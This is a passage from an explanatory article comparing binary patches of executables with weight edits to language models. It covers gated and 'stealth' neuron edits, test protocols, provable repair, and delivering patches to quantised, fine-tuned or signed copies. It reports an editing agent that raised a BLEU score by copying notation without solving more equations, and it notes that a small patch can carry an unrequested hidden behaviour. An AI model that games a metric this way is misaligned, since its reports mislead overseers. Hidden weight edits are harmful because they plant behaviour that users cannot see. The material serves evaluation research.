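| AlphaEdit (no gate) | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| HoReN | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Comparing directions instead of distances raised success on reworded questions from 7% to 33%, because the length of an activation vector varies with the wording. The rest of the gain came from moving each new vector slightly towards the stored keys before the comparison, giving the most similar keys the most weight. If nearly all the weight falls on the right key, the paraphrase's similarity in the worked example rises from 0.85 to about 0.88. That is still below 0.9, but HoReN uses lower thresholds, 0.80 to 0.85 for Llama models and 0.55 to 0.60 for Qwen models. HoReN moves each vector only once, because repeating the step would also bring unrelated inputs closer to the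 keys.

HoReN stayed above 89% on all three measures after 50,000 edits, but the unrelated questions in this benchmark are easy to tell apart from the edits. In another benchmark, where the unrelated questions shared subjects and relations with the edited facts, HoReN kept only 63–68% of the answers to them.

Published results for WISE differ widely. Fang, Xie and Ran report 30% success on the edited questions after 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, while Singh reports 99.9% after the same number of edits to the same model, with facts from the same dataset. A likely reason is that Singh cleared the memory before each new edit in the main tests, so the edits couldn't interfere with one another.

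Other successors change how the edits are stored. *MEMOIR* adds a second matrix beside the original one and activates only some of its columns for each input, so new edits overwrite fewer old ones. Codebooks keep growing as edits are added, and HoReN's gains about four million numbers for every 1,000 edits. *LadderEdit* (2026) proposes keeping a compressed version of every edit and using more memory only for edits that need more precision.

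### Using a neuron as the gate

All these designs change the architecture, so whoever runs the model needs extra code. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, show that an ordinary neuron can do the same job. A neuron already computes a dot product, and its activation function suppresses negative results. Its incoming weights can therefore hold the key and the threshold, while its column in the down-projection holds the correction. With the activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the detector from the worked example becomes

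`activation = ReLU(10 (k·x − 0.9))`

This gives 1 for the original question and 0 for the other two. A score of 0.95 would give 0.5, so the gate can be partly open, whereas a conditional jump is either taken or not.

Sutton and colleagues use such neurons in two ways. They can add a block, which they call a jet-pack, with one neuron per correction. The block works best about halfway through the model. It subtracts the average vector of ordinary text before scaling each vector to length 1, which makes different inputs easier to tell apart. They can also overwrite an existing neuron, which leaves the architecture unchanged, so the edited checkpoint loads in ordinary software.

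Their threshold is much stricter than 0.9. It corresponds to a score of 0.995, or an angle of less than 6 degrees from the key. They prove a limit on how often other texts can trigger such a detector, and the idea behind it is simple. Let p be the share of ordinary texts that trigger it. Two texts chosen at random both trigger it with probability p². Both then lie within 6 degrees of the key, and therefore within 12 degrees of each other. If P is the probability that two random texts are that similar, then

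`p² ≤ P, and therefore p ≤ √P`

For example, if one pair in a million is that similar, at most one text in a thousand triggers the detector.

In a space with many dimensions, random directions are rarely close together, so P is small. But a model's vectors don't spread evenly over the whole space. The paper therefore defines an intrinsic dimension n from P itself:

`n = −1 − log₂ P, so p ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2)`

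Every two extra dimensions halve the limit. In the models tested, the intrinsic dimension was usually far below the number of coordinates and was highest near the middle layers, where the edits worked best. The limit applies to texts drawn at random, so it can't be relied on for a particular question that closely resembles the edited one.

With 10,000 corrections in one added block, 99.8% worked on Llama 3 8B and all worked on GPT-J. The false-positive rates on other prompts from the same dataset were 0.08% and 0.02%, respectively. The success rates exclude corrections that failed on their own, because those were left out of the block. Each correction is meant for a single prompt, so someone who rewords the question may well get the old answer.

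### Overwriting a neuron and filling a gap in an executable

Overwriting a neuron resembles putting new code into the padding between functions, or over a function that the program never calls. The program still works as before because it never runs those bytes. No neuron in a network is known to be unused, so Sutton and colleagues choose the one with the smallest incoming weights and assume that it matters little.

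The assumption held well in tests. Overwriting one neuron in GPT-J left the model's perplexity on a large sample of text unchanged to four decimal places. Its score on a small set of science questions fell from 48.90% to 48.44%. Setting the neuron to zero without adding a correction caused the same drop, so the drop came from losing the original neuron rather than from adding the new one. These tests replaced only one neuron at a time, so they don't show how many neurons in a layer could be replaced without harming the model's performance.

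### Where the comparison with a jump fails

A program can check for error code 42 exactly, but a detector in a network measures similarity, so it can fire on inputs it should ignore and miss inputs it should catch. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) points out that a search for the best match always returns something, even when the memory holds nothing relevant. Its gate therefore also uses the gap between the best and second-best matches, and the probability the model assigns to the stored answer.

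A stricter threshold doesn't always help. When Singh raised one from 0.85 to 0.97, no decisions changed, because the wrong matches already scored above 0.97. Standard benchmarks hardly test whether a gate stays closed when it should, so high scores on them are weak evidence that it does. Singh tried every action on 1,689 questions from three of these benchmarks, and ignoring the stored edits was never the only right choice, because every question was about an edited fact. When Singh removed the relevant edit for half of the questions, ignoring the stored edits was the only right choice for 52.

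Even when the gate opens for the right input, the effects of a gated edit are harder to contain than those of a trampoline. Code added to a program can restore every register before it returns, but a correction to a model's activations stays in the residual stream, where every later layer reads it, and attention carries it to later tokens. Once the gate is open, a gated edit is therefore no more contained than an ungated one.

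Singh's own editor, INLAY, avoids this by acting after the last layer. It raises the logit of each token in the stored answer, and when its gate is closed, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the unedited model's. But the model can only repeat the stored answer, not reason from it, because no layers remain after the edit. On a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes the facts that follow from it and leaves other facts about the subject the same, INLAY scored 28.7% with Qwen2.5-7B. Retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 43.8%.

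## Checking what a patch has changed

Anyone who patches a program or a model has to check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has changed. Testing a few examples can show whether the fault is gone, but checking for other changes is harder because it concerns every other input. That check is much easier for an executable than for model weights.

### From a byte comparison to a proof

Comparing the old and new executables byte by byte shows exactly what changed. For the patch that turned a minimum into a maximum, only one byte differs, and a disassembler shows that it belongs to a `csel` instruction. That instruction writes only to the register `w0`, so immediately after it runs, the two programs can differ only in the value of `w0`.

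Control-flow analysis then finds the functions that call the patched one and the paths that lead to the changed instruction, so testers can concentrate on those paths. If the program computes some jump targets while running, the analysis may miss a path, so testers have to allow for callers it did not find.

Tests still cover only a sample of inputs. A function that compares two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, too many to try, but a proof can cover them all. An equivalence checker translates both versions of the function into formulas and uses a solver to search for an input on which they give different results. If the solver proves there is none, the versions are equivalent.

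A repair is supposed to change some results, so the tester has to specify which ones. Suppose a patch makes a program reject messages longer than 64 bytes. The proof then has two parts:

`length ≤ 64: the new version gives the same result as the old one`

`length > 64: the new version returns an error`

If either part is false, the solver can produce a message that violates that part, and the message is also a useful test case. But if the limit should have been 32 bytes, both parts can be true while the bug remains. The proof also relies on the disassembly and the description of what each instruction does being correct.

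DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started its Assured Micropatching programme to produce such proofs for old military software. DARPA (2019) described engineers writing and testing patches by hand, with "minimal assurances" that the system would keep working. A micropatch changes as few bytes as possible, so there is less to prove.

DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) reports that the programme produced patches for known vulnerabilities in embedded systems, the computers built into other equipment. The patches came with proofs that they preserve the system's original functions, and this cut the time for testing and deployment from months to days. DARPA doesn't say how many patches this figure is based on or how large the patched programs were.

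VIBES, one of the programme's tools, compiles a patch written as source code and fits it into the existing executable. According to Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities*, it then proves that the patch has made only the intended change. The owner can use the proof as evidence when the patched system has to be certified again.

### What a comparison of two checkpoints leaves open

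Comparing two checkpoints also gives an exact list of changes. For Astra's repair of Qwen's loops, the list has 130,188 entries in two matrices. A tester can then calculate the size and rank of the change and see which neurons' columns it affects.

Sometimes a person can work out the purpose of an edit from the changed weights. Koltcov and colleagues describe an edit that adds multiples of a single vector to 85 columns in a model's last layer. The vector combines the stored vectors of two tokens that the edit favours and subtracts those of two that it discourages. Someone could identify all four tokens by comparing the vector with those stored for the model's vocabulary.

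The list doesn't limit which inputs the edit affects, because every token passes through the changed matrix. The size of the change is also a poor guide to its effect. Raising the second-best token's logit by 0.03 changes the model's top choice if the best two logits are 10.00 and 9.98, but not if they are 10 and 7. The tester can measure these gaps on sample texts, but not on every text that someone might enter.

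An edited model's answers can differ from the original's for reasons unrelated to the edit. Koltcov and colleagues ran the same unedited model on two computers with different software versions, and only 70 of 150 answers were identical, although the average score hardly differed. A tester should therefore run the original and edited models on the same machine with the same software.

### A test protocol for weight edits

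Since nobody can list the affected inputs, a tester has to sample them. A good protocol includes several tests, each of which can rule out a different explanation for a high score:

| Test | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Held-out questions, used once | The edit happens to suit the practice questions |
| Unrelated tasks | The gain came at the expense of another ability |
| Long answers that the model writes itself | The edit produces the right opening but spoils the rest |
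| Several sampling settings | The edit helps only with a setting that suits the original model badly |
| Repeated searches and repeated answers | One search or one set of answers was lucky |
| Random edits of the same size in the same place | Any disturbance would have had the same effect |
| A prompt or ordinary fine-tuning | A simpler method works just as well |

Held-out questions matter most when an edit has barely passed the practice test. Besides repairing a model, Koltcov and colleagues had a language model prune it by removing as many neurons or layers as possible with almost no loss in score. Three of the eight final repairs and prunings failed on one held-out set and two failed on another, and all of those that failed had passed the practice test by less than one problem.

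The same experiments show why one measure is not enough. In one, the language model removed 55% of the MLP neurons from a model that had to name the emotion in a comment. The pruned model passed the practice test, which measured only which of seven emotion labels had the highest probability. But when the pruned model wrote its own answers to held-out comments, it named one of the seven emotions only 7% of the time, down from 39%.

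The choice of baseline can also change how useful an edit appears. For example, switching off thinking mode gave about four fifths as much gain as the Qwen repair. An editor who has found a good edit should therefore also test the alternatives, using the same questions and the same limit on answer length.

Even a perfect result leaves room for rare faults. If a fault affects a share p of prompts, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all miss it is

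`(1 − p)^n`

If a fault affects 1% of prompts, the chance that it appears in none of 300 sampled prompts is about 5%. Three hundred clean answers are therefore reasonable evidence against a fault that affects one prompt in a hundred, but weak evidence against one that affects one in ten thousand. They are evidence only about the kinds of prompts the tester sampled. Mendoza-Smith (2026) showed in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* that a small patch with a confirmed benefit can also carry a behaviour that nobody requested.

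### A higher score without better mathematics

Koltcov and colleagues applied much of this protocol to edits of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model trained for mathematics. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working as an agent with access to the weights, made the edits. It could study 495 differential equations freely and test its edits up to 50 times on another 150.

The agent had to raise the model's BLEU score on second-order equations without lowering it on two other types. BLEU measures how closely a text matches a reference answer by counting the short sequences of symbols they share. The agent could change at most 131,072 weights.

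A separate check, whose results the agent never saw, tested whether the solutions were correct. It substituted each solution into its equation at five points and accepted the solution if the two sides agreed almost exactly. This check accepts a correct solution in any notation, whereas BLEU gives higher scores to solutions that use the reference's notation.

Three independent searches produced three different edits, each after only two or three practice tests. These are the results on the first held-out set:

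| Edit | Weights changed | BLEU gain, second-order | BLEU gain, polynomial | Correct, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 81% |
| First | 98,304 | 0.145 | 0.276 | 76% |
| Second | 3,072 | 0.133 | 0.531 | 82% |
| Third | 130,335 | 0.110 | 0.534 | 83% |

The largest edit changed 0.0084% of the weights. BLEU rose by 24–32% on second-order equations and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 on equations with a polynomial, but the model did not get better at solving second-order equations. The results were similar on a second held-out set of 450 problems.

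The edits changed how the model wrote its formulas. Software had printed the reference answers with braces around every subscript and exponent, as in `C_{1}` and `x^{2}`, but the model usually left them out. All three searches found edits that made the model add the braces. After the second edit, 28 of the 50 polynomial answers in the practice set matched the reference exactly.

The edits passed most of the other tests in the protocol. They worked on new problems and in repeated searches. Random changes of the same size to columns in the same layers moved the second-order score by at most about 0.007, so the gain depended on the direction the agent had found.

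Prompting for the reference notation didn't work either. The score stayed the same or fell slightly, none of the 119 second-order answers contained `C_{1}`, and the share of correct solutions fell from 80% to 72–74%. A short script that added braces to the finished answers would have been simpler than either method.

These controls showed that the edits caused the higher score, but only the separate check of the solutions revealed that the score was the wrong measure for anyone who wanted better mathematics. The fault lay in the choice of goal, since the agent had done what it was asked.

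Making the first edit stronger or weaker shows how far the two measures can diverge. Koltcov and colleagues multiplied every change in it by the same factor and tested the result on the second-order practice problems:

| Strength | BLEU | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.594 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.590 | 80% |
| 1.25 | 0.578 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.542 | 40% |

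Most of the rise in BLEU comes between half and three quarters of full strength, where the preferred symbol overtakes its competitor. At 1.5 times full strength, BLEU is still well above its original value, so a tester who looked only at that score would call the edit an improvement, even though the model gets fewer than half as many solutions right.

### A real gain on emotions

The same procedure produced a real improvement on a task with a better measure. The model had to classify each Reddit comment as one of six emotions or "neutral". In the practice test, the original model was right less often than random guessing would have been, and it often answered "sympathetic", which was not one of the options.

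The measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each class, it combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true cases that the model finds, then averages the results across classes. The model can't raise this score by copying a style of notation, only by choosing the right class more often.

| Version | Macro-F1, first held-out set | Macro-F1, second held-out set |
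|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Three edits by the agent | 0.396–0.451 | 0.455–0.476 |
| Edit that only forces a valid label | 0.101 | – |
| Random directions of the same size | 0.103 | – |
| Prompt with definitions of the classes | 0.135 | – |
| Standard regression, written into the same weights | 0.424 | 0.464 |

Forcing the model to give a valid label did not help, so the gain did not come from giving valid labels more often. In two of the searches, the agent trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors and wrote the classifier into the output vectors of the seven labels. The model already contained information about the emotions, and the edit let it use that information to choose a label.

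In the last row, a standard regression did about as well using the weights the agent had chosen, which limits the credit due to the agent. The regression didn't have to find those weights itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary search could have replaced the agent.

These edits would need more tests before release. Koltcov and colleagues always had the model pick the most probable token, so the results don't cover other sampling settings. The effect on unrelated tasks is a greater concern. Two of the edits raise the seven labels above the rest of the vocabulary where the answer begins, which could push words such as "joy" into answers about something else. The model also uses the edited vectors to read the label words, so the edits change how it processes any text that contains them.

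### Provable repair of neural networks

For some networks, an editor can prove that a repair works on chosen inputs instead of testing it. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) look for the smallest change to one layer that gives every chosen input an acceptable output.

The difficulty is that a weight in a network with ReLU neurons affects both how large a neuron's output is and which inputs switch the neuron on, so the network's output can change abruptly as the weight changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the edited copy calculates their values. The output then varies linearly with changes to a layer.

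They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input. It returns −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair should bring the first output to between −1 and −0.8 and the second to between −0.2 and 0. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are changes to three numbers in the first layer, the new outputs are

`output for 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5 Δ₂`

`output for 1.5 = −1 − 1.5 Δ₂ + 1.5 Δ₃ + Δ₄`

The first output requires Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. That change alone would lower the second output to −1.9, so the repair must also raise that output by 1.7. The smallest total change sets Δ₃ to 1.13 and leaves Δ₄ at zero. The outputs are then −0.8 and −0.2, both just inside their limits. A linear program can do the same for thousands of conditions, and either finds the smallest repair or proves that no change to that layer will work.

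The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur took a clear image of a digit and a foggy version of it, and required the right answer at every point on the line between them. A ReLU network divides the line into segments, and its output is linear on each one. If the answer is right at both ends of a segment, it is right everywhere in between. For 100 lines, this reduced the problem to 16,024 points. In practice the method is limited to lines and flat, two-dimensional regions, because regions with more dimensions have too many pieces.

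A repaired network of this kind needs special software to run its two copies. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by requiring each ReLU neuron to stay on or off, as it was before the repair, for the listed inputs. This produces an ordinary patch to the weights. The method handles VGG19 and ResNet152, image classifiers with about 144 million and 60 million weights. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) extends provable editing to BERT models that classify the sentiment of a text.

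Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP: Guaranteed Inner-Layer Repair of NLP Transformers*, also repair BERT classifiers, but add a second list of inputs whose answers must not change. They calculate the edit as if its effect were linear, which is only approximately true, so they repeat the calculation several times and then check every listed input on the repaired network.

The guarantees for large language models are narrower. Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, edited Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, but their guarantee concerns a measure of how much each word contributes to the answer, not the answer itself. The table gives examples of what has been guaranteed at different sizes:

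| Study | Network | Weights | Inputs covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Image classifier | 727,626 | 752 images | Right class |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines | Right class at every point |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | 10 flat slices of the input space | Safe instruction at every point |
| Hsu and colleagues | BERT sentiment classifier | about 110 million | 105 repaired and 800 protected texts | Right class, or no change |
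| Tao and Thakur | Llama-3.2-1B | about 1.2 billion | 200 sentences | Contribution of each word |

None of these guarantees extends to inputs outside the list. After the repair of 752 images, the image classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, though ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 13 to 15 points. On the digits, a well-chosen form of fine-tuning did better than the provable repair of the last layer. It raised accuracy on new foggy images by 60 points, compared with 46 for the repair, and lowered accuracy on clear images by 3.2 points, compared with 5.9. But fine-tuning could not guarantee the right answer along the whole of any line.

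The results for BERT show the same limit. The model's answers on all 800 protected texts stayed the same, but its accuracy on 2,000 other texts fell from 98.5% to 92.7%. On a harder task with only 200 protected texts, it fell from 99.0% to 86.2%. When Hsu and colleagues removed the list of protected texts, accuracy on other texts fell to almost zero.

They also calculated how far the vector entering the repaired layer could move before the answer might change. In tests, the answer did not change until the vector had moved 25 to 400 times that distance. The calculated limit is safe but very cautious, even though the calculation covers only the last two layers. A similar calculation through dozens of transformer blocks would probably give a limit too small to be useful.

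Text generation adds another problem, because a language model selects a token at each step. Even if it always selects the most probable token, guaranteeing that a single 1,000-token answer stays the same would take 1,000 conditions, and these would cover only one prompt.

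## Delivering a patch to copies already in use

Once a patch has passed its tests, a software vendor can send out a new file, or a tool on the user's computer can change the program in memory. Someone who patches a released model can publish a small file of changes, but many copies in use no longer contain the weights the patch was made for.

### The Equation Editor fix of 2017

In November 2017 Microsoft released a new version of Equation Editor, a component of Office. The security company Embedi had found that overlong text in a document could overflow the memory reserved for it and let an attacker run code. Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, concluded that Microsoft had edited the 17-year-old executable by hand, because every function in the new file, including the five that had changed, began at its old address. Recompiling would have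 moved many of them.

Whoever made the patch had to fit the new checks inside the old functions. The original code copied text four bytes at a time, then any remaining bytes one at a time. The new code copies every byte individually, which is slightly slower but takes fewer instructions, and the space saved holds a length check. The patch adds six such checks, one of which blocks Embedi's attack. Microsoft also changed the version number from 2000.11.9.0 to 2017.8.14.0 and switched on a setting that loads the program at unpredictable addresses.

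Microsoft's reason for editing the file remains unknown. Several readers of the post guessed that the company no longer had the source code, since another firm, Design Science, had written the program. A commenter who described making many such patches at Microsoft said that rebuilding an old program brings in changes from newer compilers and requires recreating its full test suite. A small edit can therefore be the better choice even when the source exists.

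### Changing a program in memory

Kolsek's company, 0patch, instead runs a program called 0patch Agent on the user's computer, which downloads small patches and injects them into other programs as they run. The executable on disk stays the same, so the agent has to apply the patch again each time the program starts. Microsoft's hotpatching for Windows also changes code in memory, which lets a computer receive many security updates without restarting.

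The new code can go elsewhere in memory, so the patcher doesn't need to shorten existing functions. Kolsek argues that this makes patches easier and quicker to write than edits to the file. 0patch has a commercial interest in this claim, but later events support it. According to 0patch's *Micropatching Brings The Abandoned Equation Editor Back To Life*, researchers reported eight more flaws after the manual fix, and Microsoft stopped maintaining the program. 0patch continued to patch it.

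### One exact build and its signature

A patch's addresses fit only one build, so whoever applies it has to know which build that is. Kolsek (2018) published the source of a later Equation Editor patch, which specifies version 2017.8.14.0 of the executable. When Microsoft updated a different Office library in November 2017, 0patch had to adapt its existing patches to the new versions.

Version numbers don't always identify a build. A commenter on the 2017 post found a copy of Equation Editor in Office 2007 that was compiled in 2005 but had the same version number as the copy from 2000. A cryptographic hash, a short number computed from all the bytes of a file, is more reliable because in practice two different files never have the same one.

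Code signatures also rely on hashes. The vendor hashes the executable, leaving out the space for the signature, signs the hash with a private key and attaches the result to the file. Windows can then recompute the hash and check it against the signature using the vendor's public key. Changing D0 to A0 in the minimum function would change the hash, so the old signature would no longer be valid.

Microsoft could re-sign Equation Editor after editing it, but an outsider doesn't have Microsoft's key. An in-memory patch leaves the signed file unchanged, so its signature stays valid. But the signature doesn't cover the added code, so the user also has to trust whoever supplied it.

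### A difference file for a checkpoint

A weight patch can be much smaller than the model it changes. Astra's repair of the looping Qwen model changed 130,188 stored values. With four bytes for each position and two for each new value, a list of the changes takes about 0.8 MB, compared with about 1.6 GB for the whole model. A careful publisher would add a hash of the original file and one of the result, so that the recipient can apply the patch in three steps:

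1. Compute the hash of the original file, and stop if it doesn't match.
2. Overwrite the listed weights with the new values.
3. Compute the hash of the result and compare it with the published one.

The file should contain the new values instead of the amounts to add, because the difference between two bf16 numbers isn't always a bf16 number. Including the old values as well would let the recipient undo the patch without keeping a second copy of the model.

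Maier reports that the MIT team published the repair as an exact difference file. Maier also reports that an engineer at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, rebuilt the repair from the released logs and repeated the evaluation. Identical weights don't guarantee an identical score. In Mendoza-Smith's test, the released repair scored 51.5% on MATH-500, above the published 48.1%. Returning to the software version used in the original evaluation lowered the score only to 50.8%.

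Patches can also build on one another. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) describes agents that edit a model in rounds, with each round starting from an earlier result. One edit changed fewer than 60,000 of 1.4 billion weights and produced an ordinary checkpoint that others can inspect, revert or edit further. A patch from a later round needs to specify the hash of the model it started from, so that people don't apply it to the original release by mistake.

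### Changes that rounding removes

Rounding to bf16 erased 884 of Astra's 131,072 changes to the Qwen model. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) gives a general rule. Rounding always removes changes smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and can remove changes of up to 1/256. An edit with smaller changes than Astra's could therefore lose many more of them.

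Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) found a case where rounding undid most of an edit (*Lost in the bf16 Cast*). They studied models whose released weights are all −1, 0 or +1 times a scale. Training adjusts a more precise hidden number for each weight, and the released value changes only when that number crosses a threshold. The developers' export tools round the hidden numbers to bf16 before converting them to released values. If training has moved a number only just past the threshold, rounding can move it back, leaving the released value unchanged.

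In one such model, fine-tuned on mathematics at a low learning rate, this rounding reset to zero 96.3% of the weights that training had changed from zero. The model answered 58.8% of the problems correctly before export and 0.8% afterwards. Most of that drop came from the model no longer following the answer format, since it scored 47.1% when the test accepted the last number in each answer. At the developer's recommended learning rate, rounding reset only 0.6% of such weights, and accuracy didn't fall detectably. Writing the trained values directly into the released file also avoided the loss. A developer should therefore test the exported file as well as the model in memory.

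### Quantised copies

Many people run quantised copies of a model, which save memory by storing most weights in eight or four bits. For example, a four-bit format might allow only the whole numbers from −7 to 7, multiplied by a step of 0.01, so a weight of 0.023 becomes 0.02. The original difference file doesn't work on such a copy, because the copy's hash and stored values are different.

Adding a small change to a quantised weight may have no effect. For example, if a patch adds 0.003 to a stored weight of 0.02, the sum can round back to 0.02. *CACHE-UK* (Lakra and Feng, 2026) calls this a resolution barrier. The problem is worse at four bits than at eight, because the steps between values are 17 times as large over the same range.

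Patching the original weights and then quantising them again works better. Adding 0.003 to the original 0.023 gives 0.026, which rounds to 0.03. A weight of 0.021 becomes 0.024 and still rounds to 0.02. If the original weights are spread evenly between the steps, about 30% of them move by a full step and the rest don't move. The average change is still 0.003, so the patch is preserved with some added noise.

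Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, measured how many edits survive in practice. They wrote facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 50, and quantised it to four bits with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ. They also tried the reverse order, in which they converted the quantised model back to higher precision, edited it, and quantised it again. Their error figures imply these success rates for the better and worse order:

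| Editing method | AWQ, better order | AWQ, worse order | GPTQ, better order | GPTQ, worse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 93% | 92% | 84% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning | 99% | 95% | 79% | 43% |
| LoRA | 100% | 92% | 58% | 21% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices to add to the original weights. Editing before quantising generally worked better with GPTQ, while quantising before editing generally worked better with AWQ. All these models scored about 59% on MMLU, so someone who checked only that score wouldn't notice that most of the edits had disappeared.

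Another option is to keep the patch at higher precision. *MobiEdit* (2025), a system for editing models on phones, quantises most of the model but leaves the edited vector and the layer before it in floating point, because even small rounding errors there can spoil the edit. Eight bits can be enough when the edits are stored separately. In *LadderEdit*, reducing 2,000 such edits to eight bits lowered the average score only from 0.94 to 0.93. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) tested gated edits that suppress chosen knowledge. When fitted separately to each version of the model, they scored 0.770 at 16 bits, 0.764 at eight and 0.751 at four, slightly better than edits fitted before quantisation.

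Lakra and Feng report much worse results on a four-bit model of about three billion weights. With every method they tested, the edited model gave the new answer to nearly all the original questions. When the questions were reworded, it did so for only 12–22% with older methods and 28% with their own. This is weak evidence that quantisation caused the poor results, because the edits went into a small added matrix, not the four-bit weights, and the experiment didn't include the same model at full precision.

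### Repairing a quantised network directly

In *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, Urban (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could repair a small image classifier damaged by quantisation. Rounding the classifier's 20,280 weights to four bits had lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 60.4%. Claude received the original and rounded weights as text and had to do all the arithmetic in its written reasoning, without running code.

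Most of the weights belong to 3×3 grids called kernels, which the network slides across an image. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a kernel's output depends mainly on the sum of its weights. Suppose three weights in a kernel are 2.4, 1.4 and 3.3 steps, and the others need no rounding. Rounding each to the nearest whole number gives 2, 1 and 3, which makes the sum 1.1 too low. Rounding the 2.4 up to 3 instead leaves the sum only 0.1 too low, although that weight is now less accurate.

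Opus found this method itself. When it had to repair the whole network in one answer, it changed only 11 weights and reached 64.1%. When it gave a separate answer for each part, it worked through all 2,200 kernels, changed 1,364 weights and reached 77.95%. A program that applied the same rule reached 77.8% in milliseconds, and an established method that uses sample images reached 80.7%.

This repair needs the original weights, so it wouldn't help someone who has only the quantised file. It also depended on knowing about the damage. When Opus was given only the original weights and asked to quantise them, it mostly rounded each weight to the nearest value and scored 60.6%.

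### Fine-tuned and merged copies

Fine-tuned copies present a different problem because their weights have moved. If the developer patched the base model before someone fine-tuned it, the new training may erase the patch. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this in 254 configurations. They wrote facts into several models and then trained the models on unrelated tasks. The table shows how many of 1,000 edits on one dataset worked before and after training on common-sense questions:

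| Model and editor | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning a model to erase an edit doesn't always bring back the old answer, whereas restoring a program's old bytes brings back its old behavior. When asked where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, one model output "Paris" before an edit, "Philadelphia" after it, and "London" after fine-tuning.

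Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. The model kept about 80% of the original facts through several kinds of fine-tuning, but it generally kept fewer of the edited ones. The edited facts survived as well as the original ones when Wen and Zhang edited an early layer and protected it by fine-tuning only the layers after the 40th of 48.

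Cheng and colleagues report the opposite, that freezing the edited layers erased more edits than training every layer. For 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2, they give a success rate of 60.3% with those layers frozen and 90.6% with all layers trained. But their main table gives the same 90.6% for GPT2-XL, and the matching figure for Llama-2 is 56.9%. If they mixed up the two models, freezing the layers slightly helped, and the results no longer conflict.

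By the time a developer patches a released model, people have already fine-tuned the unpatched version. Overwriting their weights with the values from the difference file would erase part of their training. Adding the change Δ to the fine-tuned weights preserves that training, but the edited layer receives different activations than in the original model, so the same Δ can have a different effect. Recalculating the edit for each copy may be safer, and each result needs its own tests.

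Merging can also weaken a patch. People often combine models by averaging their weights. If one copy has weights W + Δ and the other has W, the average is W + Δ/2, which includes only half the patch. The merged model might still show the fault, perhaps only on some inputs.

### Signed models and old downloads

Developers can sign models as well as programs. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool computes a hash of every file in a model and signs the list. Any change to the weights invalidates the signature, so whoever publishes a patched version has to sign it again. A valid signature confirms who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't confirm that the patch is good, and it protects only people who check it before loading the model.

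A developer can replace the files on a download site, and software that always fetches the latest version will receive the patch. Users who have chosen a fixed version or saved the weights on their own computers will keep the old weights. Open models don't normally come with a tool like 0patch Agent that could find and patch these copies. The developer can announce the fault, but can't recall the old weights or force anyone to update. People the developer doesn't know of may also have quantised, fine-tuned or merged copies, and each of them has to decide whether to rebuild their copy from the patched weights.
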